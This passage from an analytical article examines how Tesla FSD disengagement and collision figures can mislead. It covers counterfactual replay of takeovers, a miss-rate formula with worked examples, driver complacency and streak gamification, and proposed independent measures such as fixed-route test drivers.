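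Roth also considers whether less experienced users caused the drop, but rejects the idea because excluding people with under 50 logged miles changed the share of drives without a critical disengagement by at most half a percentage point. But half a point is a lot when nearly every drive has none. If drives average ten miles, a share of 99.5% means about one critical disengagement every 2,000 miles, and 99% means about one every 1,000. New users could therefore have halved the distance between critical disengagements while changing the share by only half a point.

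Tesla has far better data. Electrek points out that the company evidently tracks the distance between disengagements but does not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot check the 25-fold improvement Tesla claims for version 15 or find out what Tesla counted as critical.

### Replaying a takeover

A developer with the car's recordings can go beyond the driver's opinion and simulate what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. Engineers call this *counterfactual simulation*, and it takes four steps.

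1. Engineers rebuild the scene from the recordings, with the position and speed of everything the sensors detected.

2. They restart it at the moment the driver took over, but leave the driving software in control.

3. They choose how other people behave. A recorded cyclist who swerved because the driver braked would not have swerved in the same way if the car had kept going, so engineers need a model of how cyclists react.

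4. They run the scene many times with small changes, and record how often the car hits something and how hard.

In the stop-sign example, the car normally begins to slow 36 metres before the line. Suppose the driver loses patience and brakes at 30 metres. In the simulation, the software might start braking at 28 metres and stop at the line with a deceleration of 3.2 metres per second squared. That is firmer than usual but safe, so the takeover was unnecessary. If the simulated car instead drives straight through, the takeover corrected a failure, but that failure would have caused a crash only if someone was crossing.

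Suppose drivers make one critical intervention every 2,000 miles, and engineers replay 100 of them. Twenty are real failures, and each would have led to a crash in one run out of 25. The drivers therefore prevented an average of 0.8 crashes in 200,000 miles, or one every 250,000 miles.

The difference between 2,000 and 250,000 miles matters for judging when a car can do without a driver. According to Electrek, Tesla's head of FSD, Ashok Elluswamy, has set a target of about 700,000 miles per critical intervention, which he equates with the distance between collisions for human drivers. If most critical interventions would not have ended in a collision, this target is stricter than matching the human collision rate.

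A replay's accuracy depends on how realistically the simulated road users behave, and the developer of the software being tested usually runs the replay. Because a replay starts from a takeover, it can't reveal failures in which the driver didn't take over.

### Estimating the miss rate

Takeovers and crashes together give an estimate of how often drivers miss a failure. Let *D* be the number of corrected failures per mile and *C* the number of crashes per mile. If every uncorrected failure ends in a crash, the failure rate is C + D, and the miss rate is

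m = C / (C + D)

A hypothetical fleet has one critical intervention per 2,000 miles and one crash per 1.5 million miles. That is 750 interventions for every crash, so drivers miss about one failure in 750. A year later, critical interventions have fallen to one per 20,000 miles, but crashes are as frequent as before, so drivers now miss about one failure in 75. The car has become nearly ten times more reliable, but the drivers' poorer supervision has cancelled the gain.

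The formula assumes that every critical intervention corrected a real failure, that every uncorrected failure caused a crash, and that crashes had no other cause. The next table shows how the first estimate, one in 750, changes when these assumptions are wrong.

| What is really true | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Half the crashes had nothing to do with a system failure | 1 in 1,500 |
| Only one critical intervention in five corrected a real failure | 1 in 150 |
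| Only one uncorrected failure in 25 ends in a crash | 1 in 31 |
| Both of the previous two | 1 in 7 |

The level of the miss rate is therefore almost useless unless someone replays the takeovers and counts the harmless misses, but the trend is more reliable. If the same share of interventions is needless every year, the error affects both years equally and the tenfold rise remains, as long as the miss rate is low. In the last row, where drivers already miss one failure in seven (14%), the same change in the records means a rise to 63%, or about 4.4-fold.

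Even a trend can mislead, as figures for FSD show. Early in 2026, Tesla reported one major collision per 5.3 million FSD miles. By the autumn, the figure for the previous 12 months was one per 6.0 million, from 1,579 collisions in 9.48 billion miles, according to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*. Suppose the earlier figure is paired with the tracker's 395 miles per critical disengagement for version 13.2.9, and the later one with 1,950 miles for version 14. The apparent miss rate then rises from one in 13,400 to one in 3,100, because critical disengagements became almost five times rarer while collisions per mile fell by only 12%.

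That looks like the growing complacency we would expect from Bainbridge's and Endsley's work, but there is another possible explanation. Tesla counts collisions regardless of fault, and better software may do little to stop other motorists from hitting its cars. The total was 0.19 collisions per million miles in the earlier period and 0.17 in the later one. If about 0.16 per million miles, most of the total in both periods, had nothing to do with FSD's failures, the remaining collisions fell almost as steeply as the disengagements, and the miss rate hardly changed. Tesla does not publish how many of the collisions involved FSD failures.

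The two sources also cover different groups of drivers. The tracker's contributors are a few hundred volunteers, many of them enthusiasts, while the collisions come from the whole North American fleet. The reporting periods only roughly match the software versions.

Both rates also depend on where people drive. The share of FSD miles driven away from motorways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year, according to the critical newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026). If the collision rate on each type of road stayed at its 2025 level, that shift would raise the overall collision rate by about 7%.

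### When drivers stop stepping in

A complacent driver intervenes less, so disengagements can fall because the system got better or because supervision got worse. Missed failures alone would barely affect the count at first. If the driver goes from missing one failure in 750 to missing one in 75, corrected failures drop by only about 1%. The larger effect comes from a drop in unnecessary takeovers, because a driver who has come to trust the car waits to see what it will do, and it usually does the right thing.

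Suppose a car has 100 real failures per million miles. Over that distance, a new owner corrects nearly all of them and also takes control unnecessarily 400 times, logging those interventions as critical too. That makes about one critical intervention per 2,000 miles. A year later, on the same software, the owner corrects 90 of the real failures and takes control unnecessarily only 100 times. The log now shows about one critical intervention per 5,300 miles. The car appears more than twice as reliable, but it has not changed, and the owner now misses ten real failures per million miles.

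Tesla gives drivers another reason not to intervene. Its cars display how far the owner has gone without a manual disengagement, and InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* reports that one owner, David Moss, reached 25,000 miles. One of his videos shows the car driving over a huge pothole and then past a do-not-enter sign to park. The car passed the sign without a disengagement or crash, so counts of those events would miss the failure. Other owners have found ways to take control without ending a streak, including pressing the park button at motorway speed.

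To tell whether the software has improved or owners are supervising it less well, investigators need a measure of failures that does not depend on the owner's decision to intervene. Paid test drivers, like those AMCI used once, could drive the same routes on every new version, with fixed rules for when to intervene. Investigators could also count the red lights and stop signs that cars run when the owner does not intervene. A manufacturer could do this from each car's position and speed at mapped junctions, even where the cameras missed the sign. For traffic lights, it would also need to know the signal's colour.

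| Measurement | If only the car improves | If only supervision gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers by owners | Fewer | Fewer |
| Takeovers by test drivers on fixed routes | Fewer | No change |
| Stop signs and red lights run without a takeover | Fewer | More |

The miss rate for stop signs is the number of signs that cars run, divided by that number plus the number of signs where the owner stepped in to correct a real failure. Replays would remove needless takeovers from the count, and a miss would count the same whether or not it led to a crash. The cabin camera could show whether owners who failed to step in were looking at the road.

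Test drivers on fixed routes could also check Tesla's claim about version 15. If the claim is right, their critical interventions should become about 25 times rarer.
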